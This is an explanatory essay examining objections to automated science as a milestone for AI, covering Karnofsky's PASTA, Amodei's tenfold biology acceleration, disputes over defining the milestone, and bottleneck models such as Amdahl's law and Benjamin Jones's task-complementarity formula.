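# Objections to Automated Science as a Milestone for AI

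## What a science-automation milestone claims

A science-automation milestone is a stated point at which AI can do a defined share of scientific research. Forecasters watch for these milestones because they expect automation to speed up research and lead to new medicines, new technologies and better AI. The milestones vary widely in size. In September 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced that it had reached a small one, an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both milestones concern only AI research. Most of the argument about automated science is over a much larger milestone from 2021 that covers every field of science and technology.

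### Why forecasters chose science

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive. He meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. That description is too loose to put a date on, so in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) he focused on AI that could essentially "automate all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement", which he thought would be enough to bring about such a future. He called this kind of AI a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA.

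PASTA need not be one machine. Karnofsky imagined some AIs learning to write papers, others learning to criticise designs or to judge whether a paper was original, and "manager" AIs sharing out the work. Different companies might build them for different commercial reasons, until some set of them could do everything in science that had formerly required a person. Nor does PASTA have to be artificial general intelligence, the much-disputed idea of an AI that matches people at more or less everything. Karnofsky wanted to get away from that dispute, and a set of systems that could do research and little else would serve his purpose. (Critics reply that his own wording leaves plenty to dispute.)

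The case for choosing research as the milestone, rather than driving or the law, rests on an argument about economic growth. Karnofsky makes this argument in *The Duplicator* through a thought experiment about a machine that instantly copies people. An economy's output depends on its labour, its capital (machines, energy and so on) and its productivity. People supply both the labour and the ideas that raise productivity. On this account, for most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Such a loop makes growth accelerate. It broke a few hundred years ago, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth has since been roughly constant. A machine that copied people would restore the loop.

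Karnofsky illustrates the feedback loop with a simple example. In the first year, 100 people produce 100 units of goods and have five ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. Every 10 units are enough to make one copy of a person. If the population stayed constant, output would grow by 5% a year forever. If the copies work and have ideas at the same rate as the original people, the second year has 110 people producing 1.05 units each, so output grows by 15.5%. The growth rate rises to 16.6% and then 17.8% over the next two years, and it keeps rising. Eventually the numbers grew too large for Karnofsky's spreadsheet.

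AI that could do research would make it possible to duplicate researchers. It could copy itself, run at different speeds and look for cheaper ways to make more copies. Karnofsky says that computers already help with innovation, but that human minds remain the scarce input and the human population grows slowly.

The argument is serious and explains why so many forecasters care about science in particular, but it rests on some large simplifications. Karnofsky concedes that ideas may get harder to find, in which case progress speeds up only if the number of minds grows faster than the difficulty does. He also notes an open debate over whether the economic record fits the accelerating pattern. In his worked example, an idea raises productivity the year after someone has it, which leaves out testing, disputes, licensing and the decade that adoption can take. Most objections to automated science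 start from these omitted steps.

Karnofsky's second reason for naming a threshold was to make forecasting easier. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he argues that nobody can simply plot how impressive AI is and extend the line, because experts would disagree about how to measure impressiveness. AI does not acquire abilities in the order that children do. Computers, for example, beat the best chess players long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats. Karnofsky thought it better to name the threshold and look for underlying trends, such as the size and cost of AI models, that might help predict when AI will reach it. In 2021 he gave PASTA, or something close enough, more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

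A 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when the surveyors asked some respondents about the automation of every occupation, the median moved to about 2138. Respondents also put the automation of AI research at about 2104, decades after the date for every task. Karnofsky took this to mean that the researchers had not thought very hard about the questions. The results also show how much the wording of a milestone can matter.

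### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known prediction of what automated research would achieve comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that once such AI exists, biology and medicine will make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

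Amodei describes a virtual biologist that does nearly everything biologists do, including choosing experiments and telling robots or people to run them. He explicitly rejects the reading, common among sceptics, that he means better data analysis. His milestone is something like PASTA for biology, with a numerical estimate.

The number, a tenfold acceleration, is avowedly a guess, but he does give reasons for it. He estimates that biology sees about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique such as gene editing or cheap genome sequencing, and that these few discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make them ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. They also tend to come late: biologists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial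 immune system, and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most such discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. Some do, however, and experiments take time, which is why he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year. (He lists several other limits on what intelligence can do.)

The CRISPR story shows that at least one great discovery could have been made earlier if somebody had thought of it, but not how many others had to wait for a better microscope or more data, and Amodei gives no count. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to his essay, calls the vision inspiring and then discusses what holds biology back. Nobody can check the prediction yet, because the period it covers begins only when powerful AI arrives. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei thought that arrival was likely if AI kept improving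 at its existing pace for another year or two.

### The path from question to use

Both predictions concern the whole course of research, from a question to a change in people's lives. A recent example of these stages comes from Robin, a team of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) from the research organisation FutureHouse. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in the sciences, describes Robin's work on dry macular degeneration, a disease that destroys sight.

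The path begins with the question of whether some drug could treat a disease. The next step is an idea for a treatment. Robin went through hundreds of papers in about 30 minutes, which would have taken people an estimated 294 hours, and one of its candidates was ripasudil, an existing drug. Somebody then has to design a test by deciding what to measure and what to compare it with. The experiment follows, and ripasudil gave encouraging results in laboratory dishes. Other scientists then criticise the work and try to repeat it. Publication usually comes after referees have read the work. A drug also needs approval, which requires trials in patients. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline. Finally, doctors prescribe the drug and patients take it.

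Robin's reading saved about seven working weeks. That is a spectacular gain on one stage and a small one beside seven or eight years.

Real research is less orderly than this. When an experiment fails, researchers go back to the design or the question. Mathematicians mostly skip the experiment and need no regulator's approval. AI research has its own stages, which OpenAI lists as deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's researchers have handed more of every kind of work to agents during 2026, but high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

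### Capability, rate and impact

People who talk about AI in science make three different kinds of claim, often in one breath.

- A capability claim is about which research tasks AI can do. "AI can propose a drug that works in cells."
- A rate claim is about how much faster science advances as a result. "AI has doubled the speed at which biologists find working drugs."
- An impact claim is about how much health, technology or the economy changes as a result. "AI has halved deaths from cancer."

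Claims about capability, rate and impact need different evidence. One good demonstration can establish a capability. A rate claim needs a comparison with how fast the field would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe directly. An impact claim requires counting patients or measuring economies, often years later. Amodei's essay makes all three claims in order and argues for the steps between them, which headlines tend to leave out.

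On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 167-year-old conjecture specifies where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, adds that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages.

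The first sentence of Romero's headline is a capability claim, and it is correct. The second is an impact claim. The headline lacks the rate claim needed to connect them, which would be some reason to think that mathematics, medicine or engineering now moves faster. Romero defends "everything" by pointing to the problem's age and fame, but these are a better measure of how hard the proof was than of its consequences. Some consequences are immediate, since many published theorems assumed the hypothesis and now hold outright, but they fall far short of everything. The evidence supports little more than asking what the proof means, as Euronews did at the end of its headline for *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

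An unsupported step from what AI can do to how fast science moves is harder to spot. In a January report, OpenAI (2026) quotes Kevin Weil, the head of its science programme, who infers from scientists' growing use of AI and the good work they do with it that science "is entering a new acceleration phase". He may be right, but scientists can use a tool heavily and do good work with it without their field moving any faster. An earlier set of OpenAI case studies has "accelerating science" in its title, but lists among its limitations that the cases are "not a systematic sample".

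Even close observers struggle to measure how much AI speeds up research. METR, an outside evaluation group, had unusual access when it tried to do this for one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence allowed several readings, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The share of research work that AI does is easier to report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, and Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, gives the company's figure. But that share doesn't measure how fast research is moving. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its own measures, and expects its overall pace of research to lag behind its counts of code and experiments.

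### What AI can do, and what critics object to

By late 2026 AI could prove famous conjectures, survey a literature in minutes and propose drugs that worked in laboratory dishes. Jedlička describes ChemAgents, a robotic chemist that found a new catalyst using data from 100 automated experiments. The record in AI research is uneven. OpenAI reported in November that its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (summarised in Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. People still set OpenAI's priorities and judge which results to pursue.

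Few critics deny these abilities. Some deny that "automating science" describes anything definite, and more of them grant the milestone and doubt the acceleration. Their main objections are these:

- Science is a social process that differs from field to field, so nobody could say when AI had automated it.
- Research tasks depend on one another, and the ones that AI cannot do will set the pace for the rest.
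- Success in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, may tell us little about biology or the social sciences.
- Cells, materials and patients respond at their own speed, however clever the experimenter.
- A finding becomes shared knowledge only after a community has criticised and accepted it, and machines may be unable to do that on the community's behalf.
- Referees, funders and drug regulators can handle only so much work, and AI may swamp them.
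- Papers, proofs and candidate drugs can multiply while reliable understanding barely grows.
- Practical use trails discovery, often by decades.

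## Why the milestone is said to be ill-defined

People have complained almost since PASTA was proposed that nobody could say when AI had automated science. When Karnofsky's series appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader commented that Karnofsky had never said how much faster science would have to go. The reader argued that "speed up" could mean a marginal gain or a gain of several orders of magnitude, and that Karnofsky sometimes seemed to assume the second.

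The critic also doubted that automating science would necessarily cause an explosion. Scientists have already automated calculation, illustration, simulation and much manufacturing, so a scientist from the past might conclude that we had automated the vast majority of science. Going from 90% to 99% automation could likewise take years, while the economy grew at a familiar rate.

The critic had an equally low opinion of the term "transformative AI", which Karnofsky had compared to the Industrial Revolution. The world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, but it grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, and software was a major reason. By that comparison, software may already be transformative.

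Karnofsky conceded that "transformative AI" was vague and that he couldn't simply give the term to expert forecasters, but he thought it pointed to something important and knew of no better way to do so. He still defended PASTA, maintaining that some degree of automation would make science advance dramatically faster than it ever has, though he didn't consider this self-evident or tightly proven. The critic replied that if the concept was too loose for a forecasting question, it was odd to forecast the year of its arrival.

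Karnofsky claims that a threshold exists somewhere. A critic can accept this and still ask where it is, because a predicted date for crossing the threshold is only as good as the threshold's definition. Karnofsky's reply is also circular if PASTA means "whatever degree of automation would make science dramatically faster". PASTA would then make science dramatically faster by definition, so the capability claim would already include the rate claim. Anyone testing whether automation leads to acceleration needs a milestone they can recognise without already knowing the answer.

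Karnofsky's definition leaves unclear which activities AI must take over, how much science must speed up, which year's science is the baseline, and whether people may still choose the research questions.

### Which activities count

The definition covers "all" the activities needed to speed up science, but Karnofsky soon softened this. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he admitted that automating 99% of what science needs might have far less effect than automating everything. For example, AI might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get a regulator's clearance. He still thought people could keep a few tasks, provided these were "quite a small and limited set".

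He also suggested that AI might not have to cover every field. Automating the development of computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough to start explosive growth. So an AI that was hopeless at medicine could in principle bring about the future that he had in mind. A biologist who heard the words "automate science" would expect something quite different. (Any single percentage for the whole of science also averages over fields that have little in common.)

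Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), examined 14 tasks that O*NET, an occupational survey, lists for medical scientists. They judged that six could be done by abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work such as writing reports, coding or proving theorems. The six are standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures, teaching, writing articles, writing grant applications, conferring on health standards, and advising doctors and other professionals. Only standardising drugs is among the five tasks that O*NET ranks as most important. The top-ranked task is following strict safety procedures when handling toxic materials.

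Erdil and Barnett say that these labels are guesses. They also asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and found a similar pattern, but a language model's labels are guesses too. The count also depends on which tasks are considered part of research. Medical scientists also teach, confer on standards and advise doctors, but research could go on for quite a while without any of that. Without those three tasks, the score falls from 6 out of 14 to 3 out of 11. One of the remaining three is writing grant applications, which a laboratory full of AIs might not need.

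Some of the labels are now more out of date than others. Some tasks got a "no" because they require physical work, and others because they require long projects, coordination with colleagues or skilled use of software, where AI has improved a great deal since 2025. The label for planning and directing studies, a task O*NET ranks joint third, probably needs revision most. Agents such as Robin can now pick a drug worth testing, and robotic chemists such as ChemAgents have made some progress in running instruments. There has probably been least change in preparing tissue samples and working safely with toxic materials.

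Erdil and Barnett also argue that an AI able to do everything on such a list could do most other jobs. They therefore expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before it fully takes over research. (They add that research contributes less to economic growth than people assume.) If they are right, PASTA is no narrower a target than artificial general intelligence, and Karnofsky has not escaped the dispute he wanted to avoid. Their argument is strongest for laboratory science and weaker for mathematics. Mathematicians need very little of the medical scientist's list, and AI has already done some of their hardest work while people still do plenty of ordinary jobs.

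### How much faster, and faster than when

Putting a number on the speed-up would remove one ambiguity. The critic of Karnofsky's series discussed defining transformative AI as software that makes the world economy's growth rate ten times higher. This is much more precise, but it excludes futures that many people would call transformative. For example, the economy could grow by 1% a year for 150 years, and by the end AI could still have changed everything people care about.

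The critic's example of a slow transition can still involve rapid growth in research. Suppose that people's time is the only limit on research. When machines do 90% of the work, one hour of human work supports ten hours' worth of research. When they do 99%, it supports a hundred. If moving from 90% to 99% takes ten years, research grows tenfold in that time, or 26% a year. For research to grow at only 3% a year, the same step would have to take nearly 80 years. So the critic needs something else to slow research down, such as experiments that take time or ideas that get harder to find. There are good reasons to expect such limits, but they don't follow from the milestone's vagueness.

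Vinding (2022), in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, favors a model in which human thinking is one bottleneck among many, alongside scientific instruments, manufacturing and energy. He expects growth to stay roughly on trend even as AI passes 80%, 90% or 100% of human cognitive abilities. As evidence, he points out that human brains have not grown in 20,000 years, while people's tools have improved enormously. This is true, but Karnofsky's argument is about the number of minds, and by Vinding's own account the number of people had grown thousands of times over by 1500, so the history is consistent with both views.

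The imaginary scientist from the past raises a separate difficulty: the percentage of tasks automated depends on when the list of tasks was drawn up. Machines now do much of the work that occupied scientists in 1900, such as long calculations, and scientists have taken up tasks that nobody had then, such as debugging simulations. If forecasters freeze the list as it stood in 2021, AI might one day do 99% of it while scientists are as busy as ever with new work. If they update the list every year, the automated share could stay at 90% indefinitely, however capable the machines become.

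Karnofsky answers that today's computers don't qualify as PASTA because innovation still depends on people. This answer works if "all" is taken literally, since research that needs no people gives the same result on every year's list of tasks. But if people may keep a small set of tasks, how small that set looks depends on which year's list the forecaster uses.

### Who chooses the question

Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI was stricter than the later definition of PASTA in one respect. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* quotes it as including systems that could fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists "unaided by humans". The definition of PASTA has no such phrase, so it is unclear whether a person could still tell PASTA what to work on. How much this matters depends on how much of science consists of finding questions to study.

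Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, divide research into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". In the easy problem, a scientist has already specified the input, the output and a way to score the answer, and only has to find a good solution, though this may be very difficult. The hard problem is to come up with the specification by deciding what a theory should explain and what constraints it has to satisfy.

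One example is STAHLp, a program from the 1980s that "discovered" oxygen. It started with two beliefs about mercury and its calx, now called mercury oxide. The first was that mercury consists of the calx and phlogiston, an inflammable substance that metals were supposed to lose when heated. The second was that the calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Together these imply that the calx consists of itself, phlogiston and the gas, which makes no sense. The program looked for the correction that would change its other beliefs least, and it added oxygen to the mercury in the first belief.

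But the programmers had picked those two facts out of many observations, many of them inconsistent. Antoine Lavoisier, the chemist who named oxygen, had no one to select the facts for him. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air took part in chemical reactions, and they seldom measured it. Lavoisier decided that it did and measured it, which turned a confusing set of observations into a problem that a program could later solve.

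AlphaFold2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a more recent case. Biologists had originally wanted to know how a chain of amino acids folds, step by step. AlphaFold2's designers, not the AI itself, decided to ask only what shape the chain ends up in. The new question was still very useful, and it let them use abundant data about protein sequences that would have been little help with the original one.

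By this standard the Riemann hypothesis was an easy problem, because Riemann had specified it long ago and a computer could check any proposed proof. It may be the hardest problem of this kind that anyone has solved. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted that some experts would call AI's ideas groundbreaking while others dismissed them as obvious or unimportant. For mathematics this prediction now looks wrong, since nobody can call the Riemann proof obvious. The commentary's other prediction, that it would be hard to decide how much credit an AI deserves, still looks right.

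Whether AI has begun to solve the hard problem is less clear. In 2024 Battleday and Gershman thought only humans could solve it, though they allowed that a system called the AI Scientist arguably addressed it. The AI Scientist generated ideas for changing small machine-learning programs, searched the internet to see whether the ideas were new, tested them and wrote papers about the ones that ran. People had supplied the programs and the goal of reducing the programs' errors, and most of the ideas were modest variations on existing ones.

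Two years later, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, find that people still choose the problem, the data and the criteria for success, even in prominent cases such as the search that led Robin to its eye drug. In their main example, a program called MatterGen can propose materials with almost any property a battery designer asks for, but the designer must decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture matters most. They confine their argument to the natural sciences and do not dispute that AI can work autonomously in mathematics.

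This is decent evidence of how people use AI in the natural sciences, but weaker evidence of what AI can do. A company that wants better battery materials will naturally tell its AI to look for them. People may keep choosing the questions long after they need to, because they care about the answers.

The choice of problem also happens more than once. Battleday and Gershman stress that scientists often discover halfway through a project that they are working on the wrong problem, and go back to change it. So "people choose the question and AI does the rest" can describe very different arrangements. A director who asks for a better battery once a year leaves nearly all the choices to the AI, while one who approves every change of direction makes most of them but may slow the work down.

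### A laboratory with two human jobs

Suppose that a laboratory is looking for a better solid material to carry lithium ions in batteries. A chemist chooses the question. AI reads the literature, picks candidates, designs the tests, runs the instruments, interprets the results and writes the paper. A technician weighs the powders, presses them into pellets and loads them into the machines. Before AI, a study took 100 working days: 10 to choose the question, 30 to handle samples and 60 for everything else. AI now does its part in almost no time, so a study takes 40 days. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore the time that the materials themselves need.)

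| Reading of the milestone | Does the laboratory pass? |
|---|---|
| AI must do every activity | No. The chemist and the technician are still at work. |
| People may keep a few tasks that don't hold up the rest | No. Their two tasks now take up all 40 days. |
| Any speed-up is enough | Yes. Studies go 2.5 times faster. |
| Research must go ten times faster | No. |
| AI and other machines must do most of the tasks on a list from 1900 | Yes, but so might an ordinary laboratory in 2021. |
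| AI must do most of the tasks on a list from 2021 | Probably, though "most" is doing a lot of work. |
| AI must do everything except choose the question | No, because of the technician. |

If a robot that takes no time to handle samples replaces the technician, a study takes 10 days, and the laboratory is ten times faster than it used to be. It then passes on most of these readings, and the main remaining dispute is whether the chemist's 10 days count against it. Bisht and colleagues would still call the AI a "co-scientist", their term for a system that leaves people at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, physically carrying out the experiment or interpreting the results. Someone who mainly wants better batteries might not mind that people still do some of the work.

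### Whether a vague milestone is still useful

Karnofsky's defence was that a concept can direct people's attention to something important even if it could never settle a bet. This is a reasonable defence, because someone deciding whether to spend the next ten years on AI safety needs a rough idea of what is coming, but not a rule for dating its arrival to the day. Precise milestones also have faults. If the question is when AI will be able to do 99% of the jobs that people now do remotely, forecasters have to consider whether the last 1% includes jobs that the law reserves for humans. That could move the date by years, though it has almost nothing to do with why people ask the question.

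The defence depends, though, on AI meeting the different readings of the milestone at about the same time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes a similar hope about artificial general intelligence. People disagreed over whether the term meant matching humans or exceeding them, and whether it covered all tasks or only cognitive ones. It once seemed possible that these disagreements would not matter much in practice, provided that AI improved smoothly, say from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate.

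AI's abilities are uneven. It has achieved gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, yet OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the complex coding needed to run finished models. One reader of Karnofsky's definition can therefore say that AI passed the milestone some time ago, while another puts it decades away, even though they may agree on all the facts. Karnofsky's roughly even odds of PASTA by 2060 are hard to use for planning, because two people who accept them may be preparing for different events.

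The concept has worked better as a guide to what people should watch. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish estimates of how much of their own research AI does, which is close to what Karnofsky wanted people to track, whether or not he influenced them. But these estimates direct attention to the work that AI has taken over. In the battery laboratory, AI does everything except two jobs, which account for all of the remaining time, so a forecaster there would learn more by watching the technician.

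## How unautomated tasks limit the speed of research

The battery laboratory became only 2.5 times faster because people still did 40 of the original 100 days' work. Computer designers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If machines do 60% of the work (p = 0.6), an AI that works ten times faster than people speeds up research by a factor of 2.17. One that works a hundred times faster speeds it up by a factor of 2.46, and no AI can speed it up by a factor of more than 2.5. The maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − p), which is 2 if machines do half the work and 10 if they do nine tenths of it.

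The simplest form of the bottleneck objection to automated science assumes that a laboratory keeps doing the same work in the same proportions. A laboratory whose reading and analysis were automated would probably reorganise. It could move its former analysts to pressing pellets, or use the extra analysis to choose better materials to press. A model by the economist Benjamin Jones allows for both changes.

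### Benjamin Jones's model

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some. How much AI speeds things up depends on three quantities:

- The automated share, γ, is the fraction of tasks that machines do.
- The cost advantage, C, is how much more work a dollar buys from machines than from people, on average, at those tasks.
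- The complementarity, θ, describes how badly a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest.

θ needs some explanation. The model combines the work done on all the tasks into an average, and θ sets the kind of average. With θ = 1 it is the ordinary one, so plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, which gives the scarce tasks more weight. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as θ falls without limit it becomes the minimum, so that only the scarcest task counts. Suppose that there are two tasks, both at level 1, and that one of them then rises without limit. The ordinary average also rises without limit, the harmonic mean approaches 2, and the minimum stays at 1.

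Jones then gives the laboratory a fixed budget, which it divides among the tasks so as to make the fastest progress. His Proposition 1 makes the rate of progress proportional to

1 / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here w is the wage and H is a person's productivity, so w/H is the cost of a unit of human work. Likewise, μ is the price of machines and M their average productivity, so μ/M is the cost of a unit of machine work. C is the ratio of the human cost to the machine cost, which means that μ/M equals (w/H)/C. After this substitution, w/H appears in both terms and comes outside the bracket. If C = 1, machines cost exactly as much as people and the remaining bracket equals 1. The speed-up compared with that case is therefore

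[γC^(θ/(1−θ)) + (1 − γ)]^((1−θ)/θ)

With θ = −1, this simplifies to 1/(γ/√C + 1 − γ)². If machines do half the tasks at a hundredth of the human cost, the part in brackets is 0.05 + 0.5, and the speed-up is about 3.3. It would rise only to 4 if the machines cost nothing. If machines do nine tenths of the tasks, the speed-up is about 28 at a hundredth of the human cost and 100 at no cost.

The fourfold speedup is twice what Amdahl's law allows. Because machine work is now unlimited, the laboratory can put everyone onto the half of the tasks that machines can't do, which doubles the work done on each of them. The second doubling comes from the harmonic mean, under which unlimited machine work makes up for part of the shortage of human work. In the battery laboratory, better analysis would pick more promising materials, so each pellet would be more useful.

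As θ falls without limit, the second doubling disappears. The formula becomes 1/(γ/C + 1 − γ), which is Amdahl's law, and the ceilings fall to 2 and 10. (Jones himself matches Amdahl's law to θ = −1. That is correct if the laboratory leaves its money and people where they were.)

### Why the last tasks matter most

The formula gives these speed-ups for different automated shares:

| Automated share | θ = −1, C = 100 | θ = −1, C unlimited | θ → −∞, C = 100 | θ → −∞, C unlimited |
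|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 28 | 100 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 84 | 10,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | no ceiling | 100 | no ceiling |

Each time the human share of tasks halves, the ceiling on speed doubles under Amdahl's law and quadruples when θ = −1. Raising the automated share from 98% to 99% therefore multiplies the ceiling by as much as raising it from zero to 50%. Automating more tasks increases speed far more than improving the machines does. With C at 100, a half-automated laboratory would become about 20% faster with infinitely better machines, but more than eight times faster if its existing machines could do 90% of the tasks.

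Karnofsky's worry that automating 99% of research might fall far short of automating all of it is justified in only some of these cases. With θ = −1 and C at 100, automating the last 1% of tasks raises the speed-up only from 84 to 100, while under Amdahl's law it doubles the speed. If the machines are vastly better than people, automating the last 1% makes an enormous difference under either assumption.

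### What superintelligence could add

The table's baseline is a laboratory whose machines have no advantage over people. Real laboratories have long had microscopes and computers, so Jones also calculates what AI could add to research as it is now. In his main examples, he assumes that machines already do half of the tasks and sets θ to −1. He also uses American and OECD statistics to put spending on things other than labour at a third of the budget.

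If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. But much of the machines' third of the research budget pays for buildings, particle accelerators and other things that intelligence doesn't replace. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, infinite intelligence would speed up research by 44%.

Research speeds up much more when AI also takes over human tasks. If infinitely capable machines took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, research would go 4 times faster. If they took over 90%, it would go 225 times faster. To make research 10 times faster, they would have to take over slightly more than half of these tasks. Machines that improved only a hundredfold could achieve the same tenfold acceleration if they took over 60% of the tasks, and machines that improved tenfold could do so if they took over 80%.

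The speed-up in Amodei's "compressed 21st century" is also tenfold, and Jones discusses that essay. Jones concludes that, with θ = −1, millions of artificial geniuses can't produce such a speed-up if more than half of the human tasks have to happen outside a computer. Amodei could accept this, because his virtual biologist runs experiments through robots and hired workers. They disagree mostly about how much of biology such a system could take over, and how quickly.

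Jones thinks bottlenecks probably occur both within a field, where the slowest tasks limit progress most, and across the whole economy, where the slowest fields do. For example, if half of all fields advanced ten times faster and the other half no faster, the harmonic mean of the two rates would rise by a factor of only 1.8. Similarly, eliminating a person's risk of cancer would still leave them at risk of dying from heart disease.

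Even with these limits, automation could still have large effects. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would grow about 50-fold over 150 years, compared with about 15-fold at 1.8%. The speed-ups he calculates are initial ones, and later gains will be smaller if discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out.

Because the model measures progress per dollar, a laboratory in the model can overcome a shortage by hiring. Hiring can relieve a shortage of technicians, but it can't make a cell culture grow faster.

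### A formula without a ceiling

Another group of economists, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), get a very different result in *AI in Science*. They split research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply a team's productivity at the four stages to get its overall productivity. If AI makes the team ten times better at design, the team becomes ten times more productive overall, even if its testing doesn't change.

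The main example is a team looking for a small molecule that will bind to a malfunctioning protein. Suppose one candidate in a hundred works, and AI raises this to one in ten. Each test then yields ten times as many useful molecules, so the team gets the full gain even if testing is no faster. Multiplying the gains from each stage suits improvements in quality like this one. But if AI designs ten times as many molecules of the same quality, they will pile up waiting to be tested. Amdahl's law better describes such improvements in quantity.

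Multiplying the stage productivities also has limits, because some of them are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The model assumes that the chance of finding a usable idea is small, but once half of all candidates work, a better designer can at most double the yield.

A single number for a stage of research can also hide a bottleneck within that stage. Agrawal and his colleagues describe a project in which an algorithm altered defendants' mug shots to look more like people whom judges release before trial. The algorithm could not describe the pattern it had found, so people had to compare pairs of faces and name the difference, which was that the altered faces were better groomed and fuller. The project's gain from using AI to find questions therefore depended on how fast people could compare faces.

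Agrawal and colleagues do not predict an explosion. They assume that some stages will need human judgement for perhaps another ten years, and they would call a rise in economic growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational. But the estimated speedup depends heavily on the choice of formula. If AI does its 60% of the work in the battery laboratory instantly, Amdahl's law makes the laboratory 2.5 times faster, while Benjamin Jones's formula with θ = −1 makes it 6.25 times faster. A formula that multiplied the stages together would set no fixed limit on the speedup.

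### How strong the bottlenecks are

There is little evidence about how far an abundance of one kind of research work can make up for a shortage of another, so it is hard to choose between these formulas.

The most direct estimate of θ comes from a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. It found θ below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. But the study estimated θ from differences between the people on research teams, so it measures how much a weak colleague drags down a strong one rather than whether clever analysis can replace an experiment.

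Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, says that inverting a single large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime. His computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate, which he takes as a strong sign that θ is low. He adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because improving a small task can't speed up research much even where bottlenecks are mild. If θ were 0, the formula would have no ceiling. Even then, if inverting matrices were 1% of the work, doing it a billion times better would raise the rate of progress by just 23%. Estimating θ from the history of computing therefore also requires knowing how much of the work computers took over.

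There is more evidence on the economy as a whole. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), collects estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, between capital and labour. σ equals 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5. One review of the literature puts the average σ at 0.3, and recent studies range from about 0.4 to 0.7. These figures imply a θ between about −2.3 and −0.4. Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits on σ between tasks, because they also reflect machines taking over new tasks.

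They also point to the fall in computers' share of American business income, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. Strong complementarity would produce this pattern, since the price of an abundant input falls faster than its quantity grows. The evidence that σ is below 1 in the economy is good, but none of it concerns research in particular.

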